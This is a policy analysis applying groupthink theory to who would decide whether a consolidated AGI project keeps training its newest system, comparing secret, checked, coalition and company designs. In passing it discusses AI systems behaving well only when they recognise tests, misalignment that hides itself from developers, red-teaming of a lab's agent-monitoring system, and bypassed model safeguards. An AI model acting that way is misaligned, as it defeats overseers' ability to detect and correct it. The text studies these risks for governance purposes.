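Glen Whyte's 1989 explanation of group fiascoes depends little on the group being close. It draws on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's description of how people choose under risk. Given a choice between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing, most people gamble. Whyte argued that many fiascoes begin when leaders see a choice between a sure loss and a risky plan that might avoid it. Discussion then strengthens their preference for the risky plan, because groups tend to move further in the direction their members already favour, and pressure for uniformity silences any remaining dissenters.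 He called this prospect polarisation. It fits the Bay of Pigs rather well, given how much Kennedy wanted to avoid the embarrassment of disbanding the exile force. In 1998 Whyte added that an inflated shared belief in the group's ability might explain what Janis had attributed to cohesion.

These accounts predict trouble under different conditions. Suppose the heads of a consolidated AGI project are deciding whether its newest system is safe enough to keep training. On Whyte's account, the danger depends on how they frame the choice, and is greatest if they see a pause as the certain loss of their lead over a foreign rival. 't Hart would worry most about a project carried away by what the system might achieve, and about staff who guess that the director wants a yes. Aldag and Fuller would look for the ministries and factions that stand to gain from each answer. Janis would look at whether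 the deciding group is close-knit, isolated and steered by its leader. Several of these accounts could be true together, and a bad decision would look much the same from outside whichever one explained it, so evidence for one is seldom evidence against the others.

### Scope, and how little has been done since

As Aldag reads him, Janis meant his theory only for small groups under severe stress, where threats and often a shortage of time rule out calm analysis. Aldag adds that Janis's remedies may suit only new groups, since members of mature groups are secure enough to challenge one another. He also argues that the remedies assume the quality of the decision matters more than, for example, the members' commitment to carrying it out.

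Researchers have not kept to this range. In *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (1998), for instance, Peterson, Owens and colleagues applied the card-sorting method to the leaders of seven Fortune 500 companies. The narrow scope also makes the theory hard to test. Experimenters can't put students under the stress of a war, and groups that face such stress don't let observers into the room. So the experiments fall outside the theory's range, and the case studies inside it rely on memoirs and minutes. The scope condition is also hard to reconcile with the finding that, among real foreign-policy decisions, more stress does not mean worse information processing. Severe stress, like cohesion, may define the setting in which groupthink occurs without explaining which groups succumb to it.

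An AGI project could also drift outside the scope of Janis's theory. If it reviews an updated system every few weeks, its leaders might come to treat the review as routine. The theory does not cover routine decisions, although a group can make those badly too.

Since 2015 new tests of the model have been extremely rare, though writers have kept applying the label to subjects as varied as juvenile gangs, Brexit and "cancel culture". *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams* (Riskin, Riskin and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few studies to collect ratings of actual groups. The researchers reused videotapes of 24 Israeli teams, each a doctor and two nurses from a neonatal intensive care unit, treating a simulated premature baby with a life-threatening condition while an outside expert made neutral or mildly rude comments. Three paediatricians rated every team on symptoms of groupthink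 and of its supposed opposite, "polythink", in which a group has too many conflicting views to settle on a plan. The researchers expected close teams in an emergency to lean towards groupthink, but the teams leaned neither way, averaging 2.74 out of 5 for groupthink and 2.86 for polythink, and rudeness made no difference.

The study gives some support to the argument about symptoms, because seven of the groupthink items were consistent with one another, with a reliability of .68. But the researchers wrote the items to fit the concept and tested them on only 24 teams. They did not examine most of Janis's conditions or whether the symptoms led to worse care, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown groupthink to be a single construct.

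Aldag argues that few researchers test the whole model because they have little to gain, whatever the result. Editors and readers think they already know what a supportive result shows, and they tend to dismiss a contradictory one as heresy.

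## What a consolidated AGI project would look like and who would decide

Janis's theory is about the small group that makes a decision, not the organisation around it. To apply it to a consolidated AGI project, we need to know who would take part in the central decision, which is whether the newest system is safe enough to keep training and to trust with the project's own research. Advocates of such projects have written much more about why a government should build AGI than about who would make that decision.

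### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for reaching AGI first. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved. As specific steps, the commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and have the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of all lower-rated ones.

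Neither step would merge any companies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He thought the United States should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. His proposal included a source of funding but did not make anyone responsible for deciding when to stop.

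Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller argument for a single project in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence (AI systems much smarter than people). He presented this mainly as a forecast, but also gave reasons to want it. He thought private companies could not keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that no company's chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in existence. He also feared that competing companies would race through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project could use some of its lead to work on safety.

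In Aschenbrenner's version, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers under something like a defence contract. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Congress would fund the project, and he suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials, because he did not want to repeat the Manhattan Project's concealment from Congress.

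He also described the central decision. Suppose the tests of a system's alignment are ambiguous and there are signs that the next generation might go wrong. The leaders could delay the next training run by three months to learn more, but new intelligence suggests that China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted a chain of command serious enough to make such choices. He was not confident that a government would make them well, and he admitted that almost no one had worked out what the chain of command or its checks would look like.

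Some people who want a national effort oppose making it secret. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025), the latter a former and first chief digital and AI officer of the Defense Department, preferred the Apollo programme as a model. They argued that secret, militarised development would destroy public trust and could start a race with China that the United States might lose, because China builds power plants and other infrastructure so quickly. Their programme would pay for research, safety work and wider use of AI in schools, health care and small businesses. It would not consolidate development in one organisation, so it would not create the single decision-making group that groupthink theory is about.

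### A national project with built-in checks

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to examine how to make a project under direct US government control less dangerous. She took no position on whether centralisation was wise. She noted that the government might not need to nationalise any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies, which might let one project monopolise the computing power needed for large training runs. Lawyers dispute whether he could do this without Congress or the courts.

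She proposed seven safety features. The most important for the central decision is a board of civilian experts in catastrophic AI risks, to which Congress would give legal power to approve or forbid the project's riskiest steps. She suggested modeling it on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The President appoints up to five members to the Safety Board, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party.

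At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. The suggested checkpoints come before and after pre-training (the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of data), before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before it gains access to new systems, data or computing power. Going ahead would require a supermajority of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse did not specify the fraction, but on a board of five, two-thirds would mean four votes, so two members could block approval. The President could halt training alone, and any member of the technical staff could trigger a short pause. Under her design, nobody could order training to continue after the board refused.

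She acknowledged that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for systems far more advanced than today's, so a board that kept to the rule would probably have to order pauses. The board is supposed to judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, but she conceded that worry about foreign competitors could still make its members more tolerant of risk. The board would therefore face much the same dilemma as Aschenbrenner's leaders, but with a formal vote and an instruction to refuse if the evidence was inadequate.

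### A coalition project

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed an international version in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He modelled it on Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. He offered the proposal as work in progress and expected many of the details to be wrong. He wanted the project to have a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time, so that it could slow down or pause when necessary. He also wanted to prevent any one country, including the United States, from using control of superintelligence to establish a dictatorship.

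The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed to stop training the most advanced models, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could invest, but only countries could vote. The project would contract development out to one or more existing AI companies.

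A board of governors would run the project, with a representative from every country that had made more than 1 per cent of the investment. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). On MacAskill's figures, the founders together would have 67 per cent of the equity, just over the two-thirds threshold.

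His examples of major decisions are the system's alignment targets, the release of its weights, and deployment, but not continued training. Unless a treaty added training to the list, the United States could keep training on its own authority but would need its partners' consent to use the system for the project's research, assuming that internal use counts as deployment. The partners would also have some physical control, because the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders. MacAskill meant these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project, but a government that had lost a vote on training could also use a kill switch.

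He acknowledged that the coalition might be more bureaucratic than a purely American project, and that this could cause it to fall behind or make mistakes that lead to an AI takeover.

### The case against centralising

Forethought's researchers had earlier concluded, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), that merging the West's AGI developers would probably be harmful overall, though they stressed that they were very unsure. Their main worry was concentration of power. A sole project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and its closeness to the US government would make it easier for a small group to use it to seize power.

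They also doubted the benefits. Merging might give the United States a larger lead, but it might also prompt China to centralise and try harder to steal the weights. Regulation could restrain a race between Western companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, because companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

Some of these arguments bear directly on groupthink. A merger would remove the rivals who examine a developer's systems and criticise them from outside. Forethought's researchers also expected that if a government justified a merger as the way to beat China, its leaders would find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead. They added that the checks inside a single project are a matter of policy, so powerful leaders could drop them, whereas a company cannot abolish its competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse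 saw an advantage in a single project, which could set one threshold for pausing without fearing that a less careful competitor would profit. Much therefore depends on whether rival companies mostly criticise each other or mostly push each other to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors take openness to an extreme in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies reach the frontier.

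### How far the US government had moved by December 2026

The government programme that sounds most like these proposals is the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025 and compared with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It funds scientific research that uses AI, but does not merge the companies that build the most advanced models. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026).

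The government has moved further towards controlling the release of those models. In an order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

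Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that the ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The ban followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things. A White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

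The Just Security article *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government did not publish its directive, so outsiders could not examine the reasoning. Tech Policy Press described the legal authority as unsettled, because the weights of such models stay on servers in the United States and only access to them crosses the border. The department later eased the ban, and both models returned on 1 July.

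On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received permission for a broad launch in July. In August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but kept it secret. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts this history. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also found that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system.

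This controls who may use a finished model. The framework does not require companies to ask permission before training a system or using it in their own research, so the central decision remains with them. But the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees shows that the government can intervene in a lab's internal operations when it wants to.

Congress has not given the system a legal basis. Members have introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress regards as early attempts to address this. The center wants Congress to consider giving the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. This power would constrain separate developers without merging them into one project.

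Others want the government to own the developers. In June, Trump said it might take equity stakes in leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and three days later wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he did not want to rescue the owners. The constitution would allow the government to take a company's shares if it paid just compensation. Porcaro suggested in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026) that the price might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to go public. Adam Thierer argued against government control or ownership of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).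 Ownership alone would not consolidate development, though, since a government could own several labs and leave them to compete.

### Four cases and their deciding groups

The proposals suggest three versions of a consolidated project to compare with today's companies. In each case, the deciding group is the people whose agreement is enough for training or internal use to go ahead. It is important to define the group in advance, because an analyst who chooses it afterwards can pick the members who fit the theory, as critics might say Janis did with Watergate.

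| Case | Who develops the system | Deciding group | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret national project | Merged American labs in a classified programme | The director, the chief scientists and a few senior security officials | The President |
| Checked national project | The same labs, with Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards | An independent board of about five experts | The President; technical staff, for a short time |
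| Coalition project | Contractors working for the member governments | The US governor and the officials who instruct that governor, joined by other founders' governors for major decisions | Founding governments, through the kill switches |
| Separate companies | Several competing companies | The chief executive and a few senior managers in each | The company's own board; the government, mainly at release |

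The secret national project is the one Aschenbrenner describes, with no independent body that could overrule its leaders. The public might know the project exists and the Senate might confirm its officials, but neither of these would give an outsider a part in deciding whether to delay a training run. Aschenbrenner did not name the decision-makers, so the group in the table is inferred from his chain of command. The President might make the final choice, but he would depend on what this group told him, much as Kennedy depended on the CIA and his advisers.

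In the checked project, the board decides, but the project's leaders and technical teams prepare the evidence. If the leaders had convinced themselves that the system was safe, the board could receive a one-sided case. The board's independence would therefore depend partly on staff and channels that let it hear directly from doubters.

The coalition's formal body could have well over nine members, too many for the close inner circle that Janis had in mind. But American votes are enough to continue training, so the group making that decision might be a few officials in Washington and the contractor's managers. The group deciding on deployment would include people whom other governments appointed and could recall.

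The companies have several deciding groups between them, and a condition that holds in one may not hold in another. If one company's leaders wrongly conclude that a system is safe, a competitor's leaders may still judge their own system correctly. But if one company rightly stops, the others can carry on. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) wrote that if a company refuses to develop a harmful product, another may fill the gap. He nevertheless preferred a model close to today's arrangement, with stronger corporate boards, wide international shareholding and government safety rules. He also described existing powers that could let a government shut down development until a company met certain standards. If the US government began to use that power routinely, the separate companies would come to resemble the checked project.

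### Scoring the conditions

Each antecedent condition gets one of three scores in each case.

- **Met**: the design or the circumstances would probably produce the condition in the deciding group, and nothing with real force would counteract it.
- **Partly met**: the condition would be present in a weaker form, or a binding rule would offset some of it, or it would hold for only some of the group or some of the companies.
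- **Not met**: the condition would probably be absent, or the design would prevent it.

Kennedy's advisers before the Bay of Pigs met some of groupthink theory's conditions but not others. They were insulated, because Rusk kept three officials' objections from the group. They were partly cohesive, since they were loyal to Kennedy but had worked together for less than three months. They did not have temporarily low self-esteem, because the new administration had had no recent failure.

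The scores for the proposed projects assume that the rules work as written. This favours the checked project, because its rules count in full even though leaders under pressure might ignore them. Where a design leaves something open, the score is based on the incentives leaders would face and on how comparable organisations have behaved. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because tests of Janis's model suggest that which conditions a group meets matters more than how many.

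## Insulation and secrecy

Janis's original list of conditions for groupthink included insulation, which limits the information and advice that reach the deciding group. Secrecy, which limits what outsiders learn about the group's work, usually causes insulation because outsiders cannot criticise a plan they have never heard of, and the group cannot consult experts without letting them into the secret. But either can occur alone. An intelligence agency hides its own work and still collects information widely, while the head of a very open company may listen to nobody. For a consolidated AGI project, the important question is how far secrecy would keep warnings and expert advice from the people making the central decision.

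### How insulation misleads a group

The simplest harm of insulation is that the group never hears from people who know something its members don't. Suppose the leaders of an AGI project rely on one method of checking whether their newest system is deceiving them, and a researcher elsewhere has found a way to fool that method. If she does not know they use it and they do not know about her work, neither has a reason to contact the other.

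Only a few people may handle the information that does reach an insulated group. Before the Bay of Pigs, three officials' objections got no further than Dean Rusk. In an open organisation, someone who holds back a warning often only delays it, because the same warning can arrive through a newspaper, a rival or a conference. In an insulated group the warning may have no other route, so insulation gives mindguards most of their power.

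Members of an insulated group may also treat one another's confidence as evidence. Suppose five leaders start with even odds that a system is safe, and each concludes from test results that the probability is 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. If each had seen separate tests with unrelated errors, the combined odds would be 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9 per cent. If all five had read the same report, they would share one piece of evidence, and the probability would still be 80 per cent. People in a meeting rarely adjust for shared evidence, and tend to feel surer each time a colleague agrees. An outsider with separate evidence may therefore be more useful than another colleague, even a more expert one.

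### The evidence on insulated groups

When Esser reviewed the research in 1998, only one laboratory study had examined insulation. This was Moorhead and Montanari's 1986 study of business students. The insulated teams discussed fewer alternatives and made worse decisions. They also felt more vulnerable than the other teams and consulted experts more often, whereas Janis's theory predicts an illusion of invulnerability and a poor search for information.

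One explanation is that these teams knew they were cut off and tried to compensate. Another is that teams in trouble looked for help and also felt isolated, which may have happened because the researchers measured insulation with a questionnaire and did not assign it. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, note that none of the symptoms of groupthink or defective decision-making in the 1986 study had a significant effect on performance. So the insulated teams did worse, but apparently not because of groupthink. This is awkward for Janis's theory, but insulation should still worry anyone planning a secret project, since a group can decide badly just because it knows too little.

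Choi and Kim's own study comes closest to a later test. They asked 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations about a crisis that each team had faced in the past year. Teams that had communicated more with outsiders, and drawn more on their help and resources, reported better results (a correlation of .56, where 1 would be a perfect match). Activity within the team was only weakly related to results (.16). The researchers split each team in two and compared one half's account of the team's activities with the other half's account of the results, so that one person's rosy memory could not produce the correlation. But both halves already knew how the crisis had ended, which may have colored their accounts of what the team did.

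The study is weaker evidence about insulation than the .56 suggests, because much of the outside contact it measured was practical help, which an AGI project could get from its suppliers without receiving any criticism. Choi and Kim asked separately, as part of their scale for defective decision-making, whether the team had sought expert advice from outside and whether it had considered advice that contradicted its preferred solution. That scale did not significantly predict results.

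The case studies are more consistent but less informative. Researchers found insulation in Nixon's circle during Watergate, the Ford Motor Company's decision to produce the Edsel, the Iran–Contra affair, the Challenger launch, and a price-fixing conspiracy among American electrical manufacturers in the 1950s. All of these ended badly, and several of the groups were hiding something illegal, so the secrecy may have been a result of the plan rather than its cause. The jury in the DeLorean trial was also insulated but showed no symptoms of groupthink. Jurors deliberate in private, but only after hearing the prosecution and defence challenge each other's case.

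Nobody seems to have compared decision groups that work under classification with similar groups that do not. The historical record would be a biased sample for such a comparison. The public learned about the Bay of Pigs and Iran–Contra because they went wrong, while a covert decision that went well may still be secret. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that groups deprived of outside information tend to decide worse, but it gives much less support to Janis's explanation that insulation harms decisions by strengthening members' desire to agree.

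### Walls inside the project

A classified project would keep out the rest of the world, and would probably also divide its own staff. Compartmentalisation gives each team only the information its task requires, which limits what any one spy or leaker can take. AI companies already do this. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, drawing on a Financial Times report, describes "information tenting", in which employees can reach only the projects they are cleared for. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices. One person familiar with the rules said, "You either had everything or nothing", though the company has since refined them. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that the restrictions separated even senior staff, frustrated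 some teams and slowed collaboration.

In principle, separating teams could improve a group's judgment. Teams that cannot confer are less likely to copy one another's mistakes, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among five leaders who have read the same report. To get this benefit, a project would have to give two teams the same question, let them use different methods, and collect both answers before either team heard the other's. This deliberate duplication takes time and scarce staff.

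Ordinary compartmentalisation instead gives each team a different question. Suppose the testing team notices that a system behaves especially well when it seems to recognise a test, while the training team knows that a recent change rewarded the system for passing similar tests. Together these facts suggest that the good test results mean very little, but separately each looks like a minor technical detail. Only the leaders can connect them, and they read summaries written by team heads who may prefer to report success.

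Compartments also stop doubters from finding one another. People who are barred from discussing the system outside their team cannot learn that people in other teams share their worries, so each may think they are alone. An illusion of unanimity could therefore arise without anyone applying pressure. This argument is plausible but untested, and the accounts of OpenAI describe frustration and slower work, not missed warnings. Still, unless a project deliberately duplicates its checks, compartmentalisation seems more likely to hide problems than to add independent views.

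### Kokotajlo's argument

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He was writing about a company working with the White House, but his reasoning applies at least as well to a government project.

1. The developers of AGI will keep it secret at first. Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically passed between the first appearance of a major new capability and its announcement. He expected leaders to stretch this period for AGI, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down.
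2. Very few people will need to know. Companies will tighten their internal walls, and AI will do more of the research.
3. As a result, only a few dozen people will have the job of aligning the newest systems and finding out whether they have succeeded.
4. A similarly tiny group, made up of company leaders and selected people from the executive branch, will read the reports. They will decide which concerns to dismiss and which solutions cost too much.
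5. The White House will hesitate to bring in outside experts, because each of them is a leak risk.

He concluded that the most likely result was misaligned superhuman systems that the small group believed were aligned.

The first four steps describe an organisation and are easy to believe of a classified project. The conclusion needs more support, since small groups often get technical questions right. Kokotajlo gave two reasons to expect a mistake. First, the people in charge would want to believe that they had not been taking huge risks and that the methods they had approved were sound. Second, some failures of alignment would lead a system to prevent its developers from noticing them. He compared this with rocketry, where SpaceX's engineers simulate a launch in detail, watch the rocket blow up anyway, and then fix the fault. If an AI system hid its faults, its developers would not see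 an obvious failure they could learn from.

His argument does not rely on cohesion or pressure to conform, so most of the failed tests of Janis's model do not count against it. It also bears on Moorhead and Montanari's odd result. Their student teams could make up for being insulated by consulting experts, but in a classified project each expert would first need clearance, and the project's leaders would have a reason to clear few of them.

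Kokotajlo proposed a compromise that stopped short of publishing everything. The public would know what the newest systems could do, and outside scientists could study them and criticise the developers' safety case, but nobody outside would get the weights. Companies would post their best internal scores on a public leaderboard. At least ten thousand outside researchers would have closely monitored access to every model still in internal use, and employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

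He thought this would apply between 10 and 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The benefit could be large even at the low end. If each of 30 reviewers independently had a 2 per cent chance of noticing a subtle flaw, they would all miss it about 55 per cent of the time. With 300 reviewers, the figure falls to about 0.2 per cent. But this assumes that their chances are independent. If the system can deceptively pass every test that anyone knows how to run, or if all 300 reviewers use the same tests, the extra people add little.

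Kokotajlo conceded that the same few people would still make the decisions, and claimed only that they would have input from a wider range of people. In Janis's terms, Kokotajlo's compromise would reduce the group's insulation without correcting its other faults.

### What secrecy would protect

The main argument for secrecy is the risk of theft, which was one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a single project. Kokotajlo also wanted to protect the model weights, so they disagree about how much else has to be secret.

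He had once believed that openness would speed up the race between developers. He later came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is a good reply to people who would hide the safety case from China. It is less convincing about terrorists and criminals, who don't have a state's intelligence service, and he accepted that openness would let them learn some things sooner.

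It is also unclear how much security a government would gain by merging the companies. Forethought's researchers expected a single project to have fewer security systems that could fail and better access to government protection. But they also thought it would be a more tempting target and might provoke more serious attacks before its defences were ready. They thought merging was more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the skill and an even stronger motive to steal them.

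Events in December 2026 supplied the best argument for secrecy so far. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, and Ma (2026) reports that they are also restricting access to their cryptographic research.

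If ten thousand outside researchers had been using those models, some of them might have found the same weaknesses and sold them. Monitoring would catch some attempts, but one leak would be enough to give attackers the weaknesses. This is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's proposal on access, but a much weaker one to his other proposals, because the companies did tell the public that the weaknesses existed and withheld only the details an attacker would need. A merger could also remove a way of checking results. In this episode, two developers with separate models and staff reached the same finding, so each could treat the other's result as confirmation.

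### How secret the companies already are

AI companies are already partly insulated, and their own staff disagree over the gap between internal and public systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

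These accounts come from anonymous sources, who may not be typical of the staff. If executives really are out of touch, warnings are failing to reach them. But dozens of insiders have told a journalist about the argument, so the executives can now read those warnings in the press. Staff on a classified project would risk prosecution for telling a journalist about a similar argument.

Companies keep some models for internal use. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased system, which it called Model 2, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, the company's strongest model at the time. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026),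 half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while four expected companies to release them publicly.

Outsiders are poorly placed to check such systems. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the law often leaves unclear whether internal use counts as exempt "research" or regulated "deployment". Regulators also need information to begin overseeing a system, but can get that information only through oversight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks how developers have used a model. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither specifies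 what companies should disclose about the models they use in-house.

On the other hand, the public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a risk report. The company began publishing these reports in February 2026 and said then that it expected to issue one every three to six months. They include some unwelcome findings. The August report raised the company's estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, because the most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what its models could do. These reports come fairly close to the public safety case that Kokotajlo wanted, although the company writes them and decides what to leave out.

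Some outsiders see more than the public does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of the February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence Anthropic had shown the reviewers, including five passages missing from the public version, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR employee, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for the first multi-company assessment of the risks of internal use.

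Rein's result is small but direct evidence of what an outsider can add, since the company's own staff had every reason to find those holes first. It also shows that a company can let in a critic without publishing its secrets. Charnock and colleagues would make this routine by having companies issue, at least every 90 days, a redacted summary for the public and a fuller confidential report for regulators and trusted reviewers. This would bring in far fewer people than Kokotajlo's compromise, but it avoids a problem he did not discuss. A company obliged to publish its faults may prefer not to look for them too closely. However, unless reviewers can examine the models and the systems around them, they know only what the company has told them.

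### Scores for insulation

| Case | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret national project | Met | No outsider has a part in the decision, and every adviser needs clearance |
| Checked national project | Partly met | An independent board decides, on evidence that the project prepares |
| Coalition project | Partly met | Partner governments can question deployment, but the United States can continue training alone |
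| Separate companies | Partly met | Reviewers, rivals and leaks bring in criticism, but each company controls most of the access |

The secret national project is the clearest case of insulation, since nothing in Aschenbrenner's outline would bring outside specialists into the decision. A government could change the score to partly met by giving a few dozen independent researchers security clearances and letting them test the systems. Classification does not rule this out, since nuclear weapons and intelligence programmes use cleared advisers, but the project's leaders would have to accept a higher risk of leaks.

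The checked project's outside board removes some of the insulation, but it would hear only the project's case for safety unless it could run its own tests or appoint someone to argue that the system was unsafe.

The coalition's score averages two decisions, deploying a system and continuing training. The other founders vote on deployment, so they have a reason to demand the test results and show them to their own experts. When the American governor decides to continue training, the deciding group may be as insulated as the one in the secret project, except that a worried partner could use a kill switch.

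The score for separate companies hides large differences between them. A company that publishes regular risk reports and lets METR attack its defences is much less insulated than one that does neither, and no rule yet removes that difference. Competition also helps less than it used to, because rivals can test only the models that a company releases.

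## Directive leadership

Directive leadership can stop group members from voicing criticisms they already have, whereas insulation keeps out criticism from outsiders. According to Rose's summary, Janis recommended that leaders withhold their preferences at the start and limit themselves to encouraging open inquiry.

### How an early preference narrows the discussion

If the director of an AGI project opens a meeting by saying that the newest system looks ready to join the project's own research, members who came to discuss whether to use the system are likely to discuss how to use it instead, such as which teams should have it first. Similarly, most of the reassessments Kennedy ordered before the Bay of Pigs were about improving the CIA's plan.

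The director's remark also makes it harder to mention a small doubt. Perhaps the head of testing has twice seen the system behave oddly, the head of security has an access log that nobody can explain, and the chief scientist knows that the last training run included an untested change. None of them thinks their own fact is serious enough to contradict the director, so all three say nothing. The director hears no objections and reasonably concludes that there are none. If the director had begun by asking whether anyone had noticed anything unusual, the three facts together might have changed the decision.

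Members can defer to the director even if nobody is afraid, because directors usually know a great deal and it is sensible to give their opinions some weight. But this director's opinion is based largely on the members' reports, so members who defer to it are counting their own evidence twice.

### Four experiments

Four experiments supply most of the laboratory support for directive leadership, which even critics such as Aldag and Fuller acknowledge.

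In 1977 Flowers put 160 undergraduates into 40 teams of four. They played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class, and each member had some facts that the others lacked. Flowers had trained the leaders to be either open or closed. The closed leaders pressed for their own solution and for a unanimous decision. In 30-minute sessions, their teams suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts than teams with open leaders. To vary cohesion, Flowers used some teams whose members knew one another and some made up of strangers. This made no difference, and Flowers suggested that Janis's theory might be improved by dropping cohesion as a critical variable.

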